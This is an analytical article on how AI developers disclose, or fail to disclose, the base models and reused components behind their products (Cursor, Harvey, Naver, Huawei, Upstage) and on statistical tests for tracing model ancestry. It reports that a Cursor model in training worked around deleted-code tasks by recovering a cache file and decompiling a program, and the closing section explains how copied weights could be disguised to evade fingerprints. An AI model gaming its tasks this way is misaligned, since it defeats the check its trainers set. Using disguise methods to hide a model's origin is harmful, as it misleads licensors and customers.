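Moonshot published K2.5 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, with one added condition. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot first used the clause for K2 in July 2025. Maffulli (2025) raised it on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to show the author's brand.

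Cursor was probably far below the user threshold, since The Decoder puts its audience at just over a million people a day, but it was well above the revenue threshold. Çelebi gives its reported revenue as more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. The clause refers to a product with a user interface, which fits the editor better than the model inside it, Composer 2, whose revenue Cursor hasn't published. Under the public terms, Cursor should therefore have displayed Kimi's name from the first day.

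The public terms may not have applied to Cursor, because a copyright holder can offer the same work to different customers on different terms. The Decoder reports that Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks. Moonshot's statement doesn't mention the display clause or when the partnership began, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement waived the requirement. VentureBeat concluded only that Cursor may not have met the requirement originally. If the clause did apply, it required Cursor to tell users the base model's name and version, which the launch post left out.

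### What Cursor disclosed afterwards

Cursor named K2.5 in the technical report it published later in March and described how it had changed the model. It continued pretraining on data that was mostly code, fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks, and then used reinforcement learning to update all the weights. This disclosure reaches step 4 on the scale and includes much of the list of changes that step 5 requires, but no hash. Cursor didn't identify the sources of its training data. It also didn't mention K2.5's image encoder, which according to Hugging Face is based on Google's SigLIP, so users can't tell whether Composer 2 still contains the encoder.

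The report also gives test scores for the base model. On CursorBench, the company's set of programming tasks, K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, which fits Robinson's statement that the two models' results were "very different". But on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Moonshot's own figure for K2.5 is 73.0. Cursor measured K2.5 at only 65.1 with its own software, so much of the apparent improvement on this test depends on which K2.5 figure one uses.

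Another table in the report fits poorly with Sanger's account of how Cursor chose the base model. Sanger had written that Kimi "proved to be the strongest" on evaluations based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The table covers three tests, none of them about safety. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted Cursor's private code better than K2.5 did and kept better track of edits to a file. K2.5 came first only on coding knowledge, though Cursor says it also ran efficiently on the company's systems.

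Cursor reported no safety tests of the finished model either. It did test whether Composer 2 followed instructions, handled ambiguous requests and interruptions, wrote good code, and left files alone when a user only asked a question. These tests are useful for an agent that can run commands on a computer, but they don't show whether it would help write malware or obey malicious instructions hidden in a file. The report's main results mention refusals only in a note on OpenAI's models, whose safety filters had blocked eight tasks that Cursor then scored as zero.

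Cursor kept Sanger's promise with its next model. It said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it had built the model on "the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". Cursor, which has since taken the name Grok Build, repeats this on its product page under a heading about the base model. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

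The Composer 2.5 post contains no safety test results, but it describes some unwanted behaviour during training. Cursor deleted features from working software and had the model rebuild them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools and says such workarounds grew more sophisticated as the model improved. Tests of K2.5 are very unlikely to have revealed this behaviour, because it developed during Cursor's own training.

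### Harvey's Tenet

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, introduced Tenet as a research preview on 20 August 2026, according to Kimi. Harvey named the base model in its launch post, describing Tenet as "a Kimi K3 base that we post-trained together with Fireworks research". K3 is a later and larger Moonshot model than K2.5.

Harvey also explained how it had changed K3. It trained an adapter of width 64 across the whole network, using about 1,750 practice tasks and roughly 150 GPUs over two months. The data was synthetic, public or written by experts, and none came from customers. Harvey named Kimi 2.6 as the model that graded Tenet's attempts. Kimi 2.6's scores determined which behaviour the training reinforced, but Tenet didn't learn from its text. Kimi 2.6 therefore wasn't a teacher in the usual sense, and a disclosure form covering only base models and teachers would leave it out.

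Harvey named K3 as Tenet's base model, so readers could check how much the training had improved it. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet scored 74.0% on a test of corporate legal work, compared with 58.8% for K3. But Harvey discloses in an appendix that K3 scores 67.5% when it runs in Harvey's own software, as Tenet did, so more than half of the 15-point gain came from the software around the model. Customers couldn't make this kind of comparison for Composer 2 on launch day because they didn't know its base model.

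Tenet's customers also knew which licence to read. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, K3's terms require "model-as-a-service" operators with more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Harvey's annualised revenue exceeds $350 million. Whether its product counts as such a service is debatable, and the launch post doesn't discuss the licence, but a law firm could raise the question before signing a contract. The Next Web also expects Tenet to fall well below the EU's one-third compute threshold, which would leave most documentation duties with Moonshot.

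Harvey published no safety tests of Tenet. It did check whether training had reduced K3's legal knowledge, and Fireworks AI reports no significant loss. Harvey could have made the same before-and-after comparison for refusals, or for how the model handles malicious instructions hidden in an opposing party's documents, which a legal assistant has to read. A law firm that wants those results will have to run the tests itself. It has known since launch that it can use K3 for comparison, whereas Cursor's customers first learned the name of their base model from a stranger's post.

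## Naver's HyperCLOVA X and the Qwen encoders in South Korea's national AI contest

Unlike Cursor, the South Korean internet company Naver built its own language model. But it attached encoders that others had trained, and lost its place in a national AI contest in January 2026 as a result.

The government announced the contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, in June 2025. According to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), 15 consortia applied and the government chose five that August: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. It subsidised their work and planned to eliminate one team roughly every six months until two remained at the end of 2026. Officials wanted models that reached 95% of the performance of the world's best and that the country could keep using if an American or Chinese supplier raised its prices or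 withdrew a licence.

### What "from scratch" covered

In the project notice, quoted by Digital Today, the science ministry asked for "a domestically developed model that carries out everything from model design to pre-training". The notice excluded fine-tuned versions of overseas models, and the ministry also ruled out licensing problems with other companies' models. This was widely called the "from scratch" requirement. But The Asia Business Daily reported on 7 January 2026, after the teams had presented their models, that the ministry had set no specific criteria for the term. An official said there was no global standard either.

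The ministry had apparently been firmer a few days earlier, when Upstage fought off an accusation of copying a Chinese model. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry's position was that a model no longer counts as "from scratch" if it reuses any pre-trained weights. That left open whether an encoder counts as part of the model. If it does, a language model trained from random starting weights would pass this test on its own but fail with a pre-trained encoder attached. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, found that the detailed guidelines left room for interpretation on encoders.

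### How the encoder feeds the language model

Naver's main entry was HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which accepts text, images and video. The technical report *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes its design. The vision encoder works on squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces at most about 3,000 lists of numbers per image. A single-layer network connects the encoder to the language model. It multiplies each list *v* by a table of weights *A* to produce *Av*, a list of 5,120 numbers, which is the same length as the list the language model uses for a word or part of a word. The language model then processes the lists from the image and the text together.

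The language model receives only the encoder's numbers, not the image itself. If those numbers are nearly the same for two similar Korean letters, the model will have trouble distinguishing them, however well it reasons. Naver cited this kind of problem as its reason for training the encoder further. It wanted the model to recognise Korean landmarks and read dense Korean text.

Newspapers reported that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters, but this is probably wrong. Someone has published a text-only version of the model without the encoder. Its model card, *HyperCLOVAX SEED Text Think 32B hf*, lists about 600 million parameters for the encoder and about 33 billion for the language model, so the encoder's share is less than 2%. The 12% may come from the hardware table in Naver's *HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B* model card, where the encoder takes about 8 of 68 gigabytes of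 memory. The encoder matters more than either figure suggests, because every image has to pass through it.

### Which weights Naver reused

In early January, developers compared the weights of HyperCLOVA X's vision encoder with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. Lee reports a cosine similarity of 99.51%, where 100% means the two sets of weights are proportional. Naver soon acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder.

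Press accounts disagree about the Qwen version. Several name "Qwen 2.4", while AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) names Qwen 2.5-VL 32B. Naver confirms in its own report that the encoder's architecture comes from Qwen2.5-VL. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, also note in *hyperclovax vision v2* that SEED 32B Think uses the "Qwen2.5 Vision Transformer". The 32B size of the Qwen model comes only from press reports.

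The question of an audio encoder concerns a different model, SEED 8B Omni, which Naver released on the same day as SEED 32B Think. Naver explains in a blog post, *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (2026), that SEED 32B Think handles speech through a separate module that first turns it into text. SEED 8B Omni takes in sound directly. In its technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), Naver says it adopted a pre-trained audio encoder, which had itself started from OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, and kept it frozen. The report cites a 2024 paper by Chu and colleagues for this encoder, and Kan and colleagues identify it as the one from Alibaba's Qwen.

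The table compares these two models with the one Naver released in June 2026.

| Component | SEED 32B Think (December 2025) | SEED 8B Omni (December 2025) | SEED 4B (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Naver's own | Naver's own | Naver's own |
| Vision encoder | From Qwen2.5-VL, trained further | Qwen2.5-VL architecture; frozen at first, then trained with the rest | HyperCLOVA X CLIP, trained from random weights |
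| Audio encoder | None; a separate module turns speech into text | Pre-trained, frozen; originally from Whisper | Described as Naver's own; starting weights not stated |

SEED 8B Omni also contains other reused parts. To generate images, it needs a component that turns pictures into symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Naver used TA-Tok, whose developers had fine-tuned it from Google's SigLIP 2. A similar component for speech comes from a pre-trained speech recognition model.

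### What Naver had disclosed before the dispute

Naver announced both models on 29 December 2025 under a headline that included the words "Built from the Ground Up". Grammatically, the phrase describes the company's "expansion strategy", but a casual reader could easily think it describes the weights. Naver did not say in the announcement where the encoders came from.

Naver submitted the 32B technical report to a preprint server on 3 January, a few days before newspapers covered the comparison. In the passage on the encoder, Naver says the model "adopts the Vision Transformer (ViT) architecture from Qwen2.5-VL". An architecture is a design, which a developer can copy and then train from random weights. Naver had also taken the weights, which the passage doesn't mention. The one clue is that Naver says the encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training", which developers rarely say about weights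 that nobody has trained before. On the five-step scale, the disclosure reaches step 3 for the design but only step 1 for the weights.

In the same report, Naver was more exact about a much less important use of Qwen. It names Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B as the model it fine-tuned to rate Korean documents when choosing training text. This is step 4, for a tool whose weights never entered the finished model. An Alibaba model therefore helped select the text used to train Naver's own language model.

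On 14 January, a week after admitting it had used the encoder, Naver published a blog post that describes both models in detail but mentions Qwen only as a competitor in the benchmarks. As of June 2026, the model card showed a box labelled "Vision Encoder" but did not give the encoder's source.

### Whether an encoder is part of the model

Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model to the brain. Lee said the language model was "100% developed in-house". Naver called the use of a proven encoder an engineering decision, and said it had comparable technology and could replace Alibaba's encoder later. Developers often reuse encoders, as Nvidia did in Eagle2.5-8B.

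But Naver gave two different accounts of how much work it had done on the encoder. In The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, a representative says encoders do "not require retraining", while the company says it added "advanced additional training" so that the model would understand Korean culture. The second account matches the technical report. It also weakens the comparison with a nerve, since Naver would have had little reason to train the encoder on Korean images if the encoder only carried signals.

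Critics argued that the encoder does part of the core model's work, because it picks out which parts of an image matter. Choi Byungho, who directs an AI institute at Korea University, said that Naver's model was unlikely to qualify under a strict reading of the notice. Choi thought Naver had the technology but had entered the wrong kind of model. Other critics worried about dependence on a Chinese company, particularly if Alibaba withdrew its licence.

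AJP reports that the 32B version of Qwen 2.5-VL is under Apache 2.0, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence. Alibaba could therefore release later versions on stricter terms but could not withdraw permission for the copy Naver already had. The 72B version has different terms, which require companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a licence. A reader who knows only that the encoder came from "Qwen2.5-VL" cannot tell which terms apply.

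Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, questioned the requirement itself. In a later Digital Today article, Lee argues that a country needs the right and the ability to change a model and run it independently, and that this doesn't require building the model from scratch. Naver's entry might well have passed by that standard, since Naver had the encoder's weights and could train them.

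For the label on the finished product, the encoder has to count as part of the model, because Naver entered a model that answers questions about images and it can't do that without an encoder. "100% developed in-house" may be true of the language model's weights, but it is false of the system a customer downloads. An answer about the language model alone would mislead a defence ministry that wants to know whether a product contains Chinese weights, or an engineer looking for models affected by a flaw in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder. Naver has since come closer to this view. In January it called the encoder "a kind of tool" compatible with the foundation model, but in a post on training methods that August, Naver (2026) described the language model and the vision encoder as the "two main modules" of a vision-language model.

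### The elimination

On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and user tests for 25. LG AI Research came first in all three parts. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that NC AI would have been the only team eliminated on scores alone. The ministry eliminated Naver because it decided that Naver's model was not independent.

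The ministry said that teams could use open-source designs but had to at least initialise the weights (set them to fresh, usually random, values) and then train them. It also said that, for policy reasons, the country had to be able to develop and run the model without outside control and that, for ethical reasons, teams had to respect licences and disclose their references.

At the briefing, officials gave a more specific reason. According to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), they said that Naver had used an open model's weights "as-is" for its video and audio encoders, in a "frozen state". This does not fit the vision encoder, which Naver's report describes as trained throughout. The developers' comparison supports Naver's account, provided they used the right version of Qwen, because they found a 99.51% match and a frozen copy would match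 the original exactly. The audio encoder in SEED 8B Omni was frozen, so officials may have confused the two models.

The mistake probably didn't change the result, because a fine-tuned Qwen encoder also fails a rule that requires fresh weights. But it could matter under a rule the ministry said it would consider for the next round, which would give different scores for different degrees of direct training. Naver's vision encoder would then presumably earn more credit than its audio encoder.

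Kan and colleagues write that the government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that auxiliary components also needed fresh weights. Officials pointed out that Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand. They also disregarded Naver's explanation that it had its own encoders and had made little use of Qwen's, because the explanation came too late. Naver has some grounds to complain about the timing, but the notice had already excluded fine-tuned overseas models, and Naver's vision encoder, taken by itself, was one.

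The ministry penalised reuse much more heavily than poor disclosure. Its experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited open-source work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let both teams advance. Officials cited Naver's own technical report as evidence against the company. Another team in Naver's position might decide to write less about its encoders, although the experts also examined training logs, where details are harder to omit.

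Naver said it respected the decision and declined to reapply, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*. Motif Technologies, a small company, took the vacant place. According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), Motif had the best benchmark results in the second round but came last with both experts and users, and LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced without it on 18 August.

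### The encoder Naver trained itself

Naver announced its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, in June 2026, together with SEED 4B, a smaller model that uses it. In *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026), Naver says it "started from fully random initialization, without importing any external weights at all". The encoder has about 637 million parameters, roughly as many as Qwen's. Naver first trained it to match images with Korean and English text, using about 30 billion image–text samples (probably counting repeats). It then connected the encoder to a small language model, trained the two together so that the encoder would pick up finer details, and discarded the language model.

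Naver had shown within about five months that it could build a replacement encoder. But it put the new encoder in a new model, and had to train the connecting layer and then all of the model's parameters to work with it. A language model learns to interpret a particular encoder's output, so in practice replacing the encoder in SEED 32B Think would also require further training and new safety tests.

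The claim about random weights applies only to the vision encoder. Naver calls the audio encoder its "own" and says it trained the encoder on about 1,000 hours of Korean and English speech, but doesn't say what weights it started from. Naver's account of the vision encoder's second training stage doesn't identify the small language model that it calls a "temporary teacher". None of that model's weights remain in SEED 4B, but the model influenced what the vision encoder learned.

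Naver also reports that SEED 4B beat SEED 8B Omni on every benchmark, and presents this as evidence for its encoders. The largest gain, 51.7 points, was on a visual mathematics test, and Naver attributes it to extra training in step-by-step reasoning. To measure the encoder's contribution, Naver would have to train the same language model once with its own encoder and once with Qwen's.

In November 2026 an Nvidia vice president said that Naver was using the technology, software and datasets behind Nvidia's Nemotron models to develop HyperCLOVA X (Kwon, 2026, *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대*). Using these datasets would not break the ministry's minimum condition, which concerns weights. If the datasets include answers written by other models, a future HyperCLOVA X could have teacher models that Naver would need to name, even if every component started from random weights.

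## Huawei's Pangu, Alibaba's Qwen and the tests for undisclosed ancestry

Developers found Alibaba's weights in Naver's encoder by comparing the weights numerically, and Naver soon confirmed the match. Huawei had denied a similar accusation six months earlier, which left outsiders to judge the statistical evidence themselves.

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub linking Pangu to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) lists six names but no institution, and the group is effectively anonymous. The paper reports a correlation of 0.927 between the two models and concludes that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model.

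An ordinary ("dense") language model uses nearly all its weights to process each word. A mixture-of-experts model like Pangu Pro has many parallel blocks, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each word. To upcycle a dense model, a developer copies one of its blocks several times to make the experts, keeps most of the other weights and continues training. This can turn a 14-billion-parameter model into a much larger one.

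Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that Pangu Pro was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also called it the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, a claim that would be misleading if Alibaba had done the early training.

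The lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. This would explain why Huawei's released files still carried a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports. But Huawei could have reused the code without the weights, so the notice is only weak evidence of where the weights came from.

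### How HonestAGI compared the models

HonestAGI looked at attention, the part of each layer that relates each word to the others. Attention uses four tables of weights, called query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). For the Q table in each layer *l*, the group calculated σ*ₗ*, the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread. Plotting these values gives a curve from the first layer to the last.

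The group then normalised each curve by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two models' curves. When the models had different numbers of layers, it stretched the shorter curve by linear interpolation. It did the same for K, V and O and averaged the four correlations.

Here is the calculation for one table in three invented models with four layers each:

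| Model | σ, layer 1 | σ, layer 2 | σ, layer 3 | σ, layer 4 | Correlation with model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | |
| Model 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Model 1's normalised values are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, and model 2's are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying the two models' values layer by layer and averaging the four products gives 0.99.

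Models 1 and 2 score 0.99 only because the spread of their weights grows steadily with depth. The calculation never compares their individual weights, and two models trained separately with similar settings could easily show the same pattern. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of shared ancestry until we know what unrelated models score.

Yoon and colleagues report correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so this pair stands out. But pairs within the Qwen family scored from 0.4 to 0.9. If Alibaba trained most of those models separately, a shared recipe can produce a correlation close to 0.9 without shared weights, and a rival that closely followed Alibaba's published design might also score high.

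The range is also less reliable than it looks, because the 66 pairs come from only twelve models and each model appears in eleven pairs. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so a curve with dozens of points contains far fewer independent values, and chance matches are more likely than they would be if the layers varied independently.

HonestAGI also checked its method on models with documented parents. The most relevant is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from the dense Qwen-1.8B. Its curves still resemble its parent's, which suggests that the pattern survives upcycling but doesn't show how often unrelated models match by accident.

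### Attempts to check the figure

HonestAGI's GitHub page soon disappeared, although The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained available. In *LLM-Fingerprint*, sweetsky123 re-uploaded the page with further comparisons. Pangu also resembled Qwen2.5-14B in its attention biases, which are constants added to the query, key and value projections. Qwen models had these biases up to version 2.5, while most other open models had dropped them. Pangu could have them because Huawei copied only the design, but that makes it harder to explain why the two models' values are similar across the layers.

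On the same page, HonestAGI concedes that some models may overlap in V and O by coincidence, which weakens part of the original case because Pangu scored highest on those two tables. HonestAGI also mentions messages confirming the accusation from people who said they worked on Huawei's team, but it couldn't establish who they were.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write in *modelDNA* that the dispute ran in the press "with no neutral party able to rerun the numbers". The calculation is simple and Huawei had released the weights, so the obstacles were probably practical, such as finding someone with the skills and time.

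*Who Built This Model?* (2026) raises the strongest published doubt about the method. It tested several fingerprints on models of independent origin and found that one, labelled "PDF", "saturates at high values". *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) says some papers use that label for HonestAGI's method. If this is the same measure, unrelated models can score far above 0.7, and a score of 0.927 may be unremarkable. The two papers tested different models, so the real range of scores for unrelated models is unsettled.

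*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a better test. It compares the Q and K weights directly, after correcting for ways of rearranging them. The test perfectly separated 60 pairs of parent and derived models from 90 pairs of unrelated ones, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5 out of 100. REEF, an earlier method that compares the models' internal activity, gave many of the same unrelated pairs more than 80.

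Ten of the 60 related pairs were upcycled models, so the test suits the accusation against Huawei. It takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card for models of the size tested. But none of the 150 pairs includes Pangu. The longest continued pretraining among them used 5.5 trillion tokens, while Pangu's training used 13 trillion, according to the documentation HonestAGI cites. A low score for Pangu might so mean only that later training had erased the evidence, but a score of 50 or 90 would be very hard for Huawei to explain. Until someone publishes a score that high, HonestAGI's figures justify suspicion but don't establish that Huawei used Qwen's weights.

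### Cosine similarity and the accusation against Upstage

Cosine similarity, another common way to compare weights, matches them one by one. If *a* and *b* are two models' weights listed in the same order, it equals *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|), where *a*·*b* is the sum of the products of matching weights and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in *a*.

This works well for the large tables in a language model, where positive and negative weights roughly balance, so the products mostly cancel out when two models are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. By that standard, the 99.51% that developers found for Naver's encoder was strong evidence.

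Cosine similarity fails when all the weights are positive. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 2.98/3.02, or about 0.99, even though one rises and the other falls. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's mean first, is −1.

Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean startup Sionic AI, made this mistake on 1 January 2026. Ko accused Upstage, one of Naver's competitors in the national AI contest, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was a 96.8% similarity in the LayerNorm weights.

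LayerNorm keeps the numbers passing through a model within a stable range. Each of its weights is a multiplier that starts at 1 and usually stays positive during training. Unrelated models therefore get high cosine similarities almost automatically, as in the example with three numbers. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a second analysis from Ko's company, Sionic AI, shows this with two more models. They are INTELLECT-3, which its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no known connection with either Solar or GLM.

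| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and derived model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Phi | None known | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | None known | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar has a higher cosine similarity to Microsoft's model than to GLM, the model Upstage had supposedly copied. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. Matching layers averaged 0.950 and mismatched layers 0.940, whereas in a copied model the matching layers should score clearly higher. Sionic AI withdrew its technical conclusion, but added that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another.

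Upstage had already responded on 2 January, when its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online, Digital Today reports. These records are probably the best evidence in the case. A model that starts from random weights makes almost random predictions at first and improves gradually, so its developer has early checkpoints that perform badly. A company that had started from GLM's weights would have no such checkpoints.

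Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that the LayerNorm weights make up only 0.0004% of Solar, and that the other 99.9996% is therefore completely different from other models. The percentage is about right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because Ko hadn't compared the remaining weights. Kim also pointed out that only 41% of the vocabulary in Solar's tokenizer, about 80,000 of 196,000 entries, appears in GLM's. But those shared entries make up more than half of GLM's 150,000. A developer can also replace a tokenizer and keep the rest of the model, as HonestAGI suspected Huawei of doing.

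The dispute ended within about two days because Upstage had kept good records and was willing to show them. The science minister thanked both chief executives. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* describes industry calls for a proper verification system.

### modelDNA, a tool for routine checks

Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026 so that people wouldn't have to improvise an analysis for each new dispute. They cite an estimate that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent model.

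The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. From each large table of weights it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, or about half a million numbers. The positions of the blocks depend on the table's role, layer and size, so the tool samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. This takes about two minutes and doesn't require a graphics card.

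modelDNA then compares four features of the samples:

- the curves of standard deviations that HonestAGI used
- the normalisation weights and biases
- the cosine similarity of the sampled weights
- the largest singular values of some tables, which describe how strongly a table stretches its input in different directions

A statistical formula combines the results into a probability. At 0.90 or above, the tool reports a link to the candidate parent. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only that the evidence is suggestive. If it can't calculate a feature, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing data doesn't count as evidence of a link. The developers chose these cautious settings because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent.

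They tested the tool on 15 models with documented parents and eight candidate bases. Thirteen of the models counted towards the score, and the tool picked the correct parent for each. It produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between models from different families. The highest probability for an unrelated pair was 0.66, and the lowest for a true parent was 0.94.

These samples are too small to support strong claims. Finding no false positives in 107 comparisons would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3% even if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't because the same models recur. Likewise, 13 successes out of 13 would be compatible with a tool that misses one parent in five. The developers interpret the result as "no errors at this scale".

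The two models left out of the score show the method's limits. One developer had compressed its model in an unusual format, and the tool gave no firm verdict but still ranked the true parent first. The other model was SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage had made earlier by extending an existing model from 32 layers to 48. The tool returned "no match" and noted the different number of layers, but a reader who saw only the verdict might conclude that SOLAR-10.7B has no parent.

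The tool can also estimate the proportions in a merged model. With two parents, most merging methods give a sampled weight *y* that satisfies *y* ≈ (1 − *β*)*x*₀ + *βx*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the corresponding weights in the parents. Subtracting *x*₀ gives *y* − *x*₀ ≈ *β*(*x*₁ − *x*₀). Suppose three sampled weights are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) in the first parent, (0.54, −0.22, 0.16) in the second and (0.51, −0.205, 0.115) in the merged model. Each merged weight is a quarter of the way from the first parent to the second, so *β* is 0.25. For real models, the tool finds the proportions that best fit half a million samples per type of table.

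Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on merges with published recipes. The developer of Monarch-7B had combined three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result "ambiguous", because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added random changes. The developer of NeuralPipe-7B-slerp had varied the mixture from layer to layer, and the tool's estimates for the attention weights correlated with the published curve at 0.999.

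The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions. When the developers left out the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B, the calculation assigned a proportion of 0.44 to one of its grandparents.

### Tests that need only a model's answers

Researchers can't compare weights when a model stays on its developer's servers, as Composer 2 does. They can only send it questions and compare its answers with those of other models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test based on how often a model gives each possible one-token answer. The paper includes 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 comparisons of different models. At the threshold where the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal, both are 7.3%. That would be about 2,000 false matches among the comparisons of different models.

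In the test, the answers of Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model, differed from those of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B by 0.141 on the paper's scale. Two samples from the same model typically differ by 0.140. *Forty Questions* (2026), which uses a different set of one-word answers, also found that each of these two models was the other's closest match, but it warns that this doesn't prove descent. Writer's service also charges for 243 tokens of input when a user asks a one-line question, so hidden instructions may affect the answers. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5, though it has named GLM-5.2 as the base of the model's successor.

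The same kind of test can point to the wrong parent. Nvidia discloses that it built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but in *One Token Is Enough* the model's answers are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Heavy later training had overwritten the signs of its origin. If that training used answers from Qwen models, the test may have detected a teacher model instead of the base model, but the result alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

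Access to a model's probabilities helps in tracing its ancestry, but many commercial services don't provide them. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) measured how slight changes to a multiple-choice question shift the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D. Their test ranked the documented parent first in all 22 cases. It was less reliable at telling the true parent from other models in the same family, a distinction that often matters for licences and safety results.

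### Disguise and distillation

A developer who wants to hide a copied model can rearrange its weights without changing what it does. A language model represents each word as a list of several thousand numbers, and the order of the list is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the order and makes the matching changes in every table of weights, the model's answers stay the same, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the original's falls to nearly zero.

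Shuffling a table's entries doesn't change HonestAGI's curves, because standard deviation doesn't depend on order. But rescaling the weights can distort them. In a typical attention layer, the model multiplies a result from the Q table by one from the K table. If someone doubles the Q weights and biases in a layer and halves the K ones, the product stays the same, but that layer's point on the Q curve doubles and its point on the K curve halves. Someone who copied a model could rescale each layer differently and give the curves almost any shape. HonestAGI's normalisation corrects only for a change of scale that is the same in every layer.

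The method in *AWM* is much harder to fool. Zeng, Chen and colleagues show that a copier who wants to keep the attention calculations intact can disguise the Q and K tables only by reordering, sign-flipping, rescaling or rotating them, apart from whatever later training changes. They recover the order and signs from the table of word representations, which every language model has, and then use a similarity measure that rotation and scale don't affect. Even so, Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, and they don't claim that their own tool can catch someone who retrains the model extensively.

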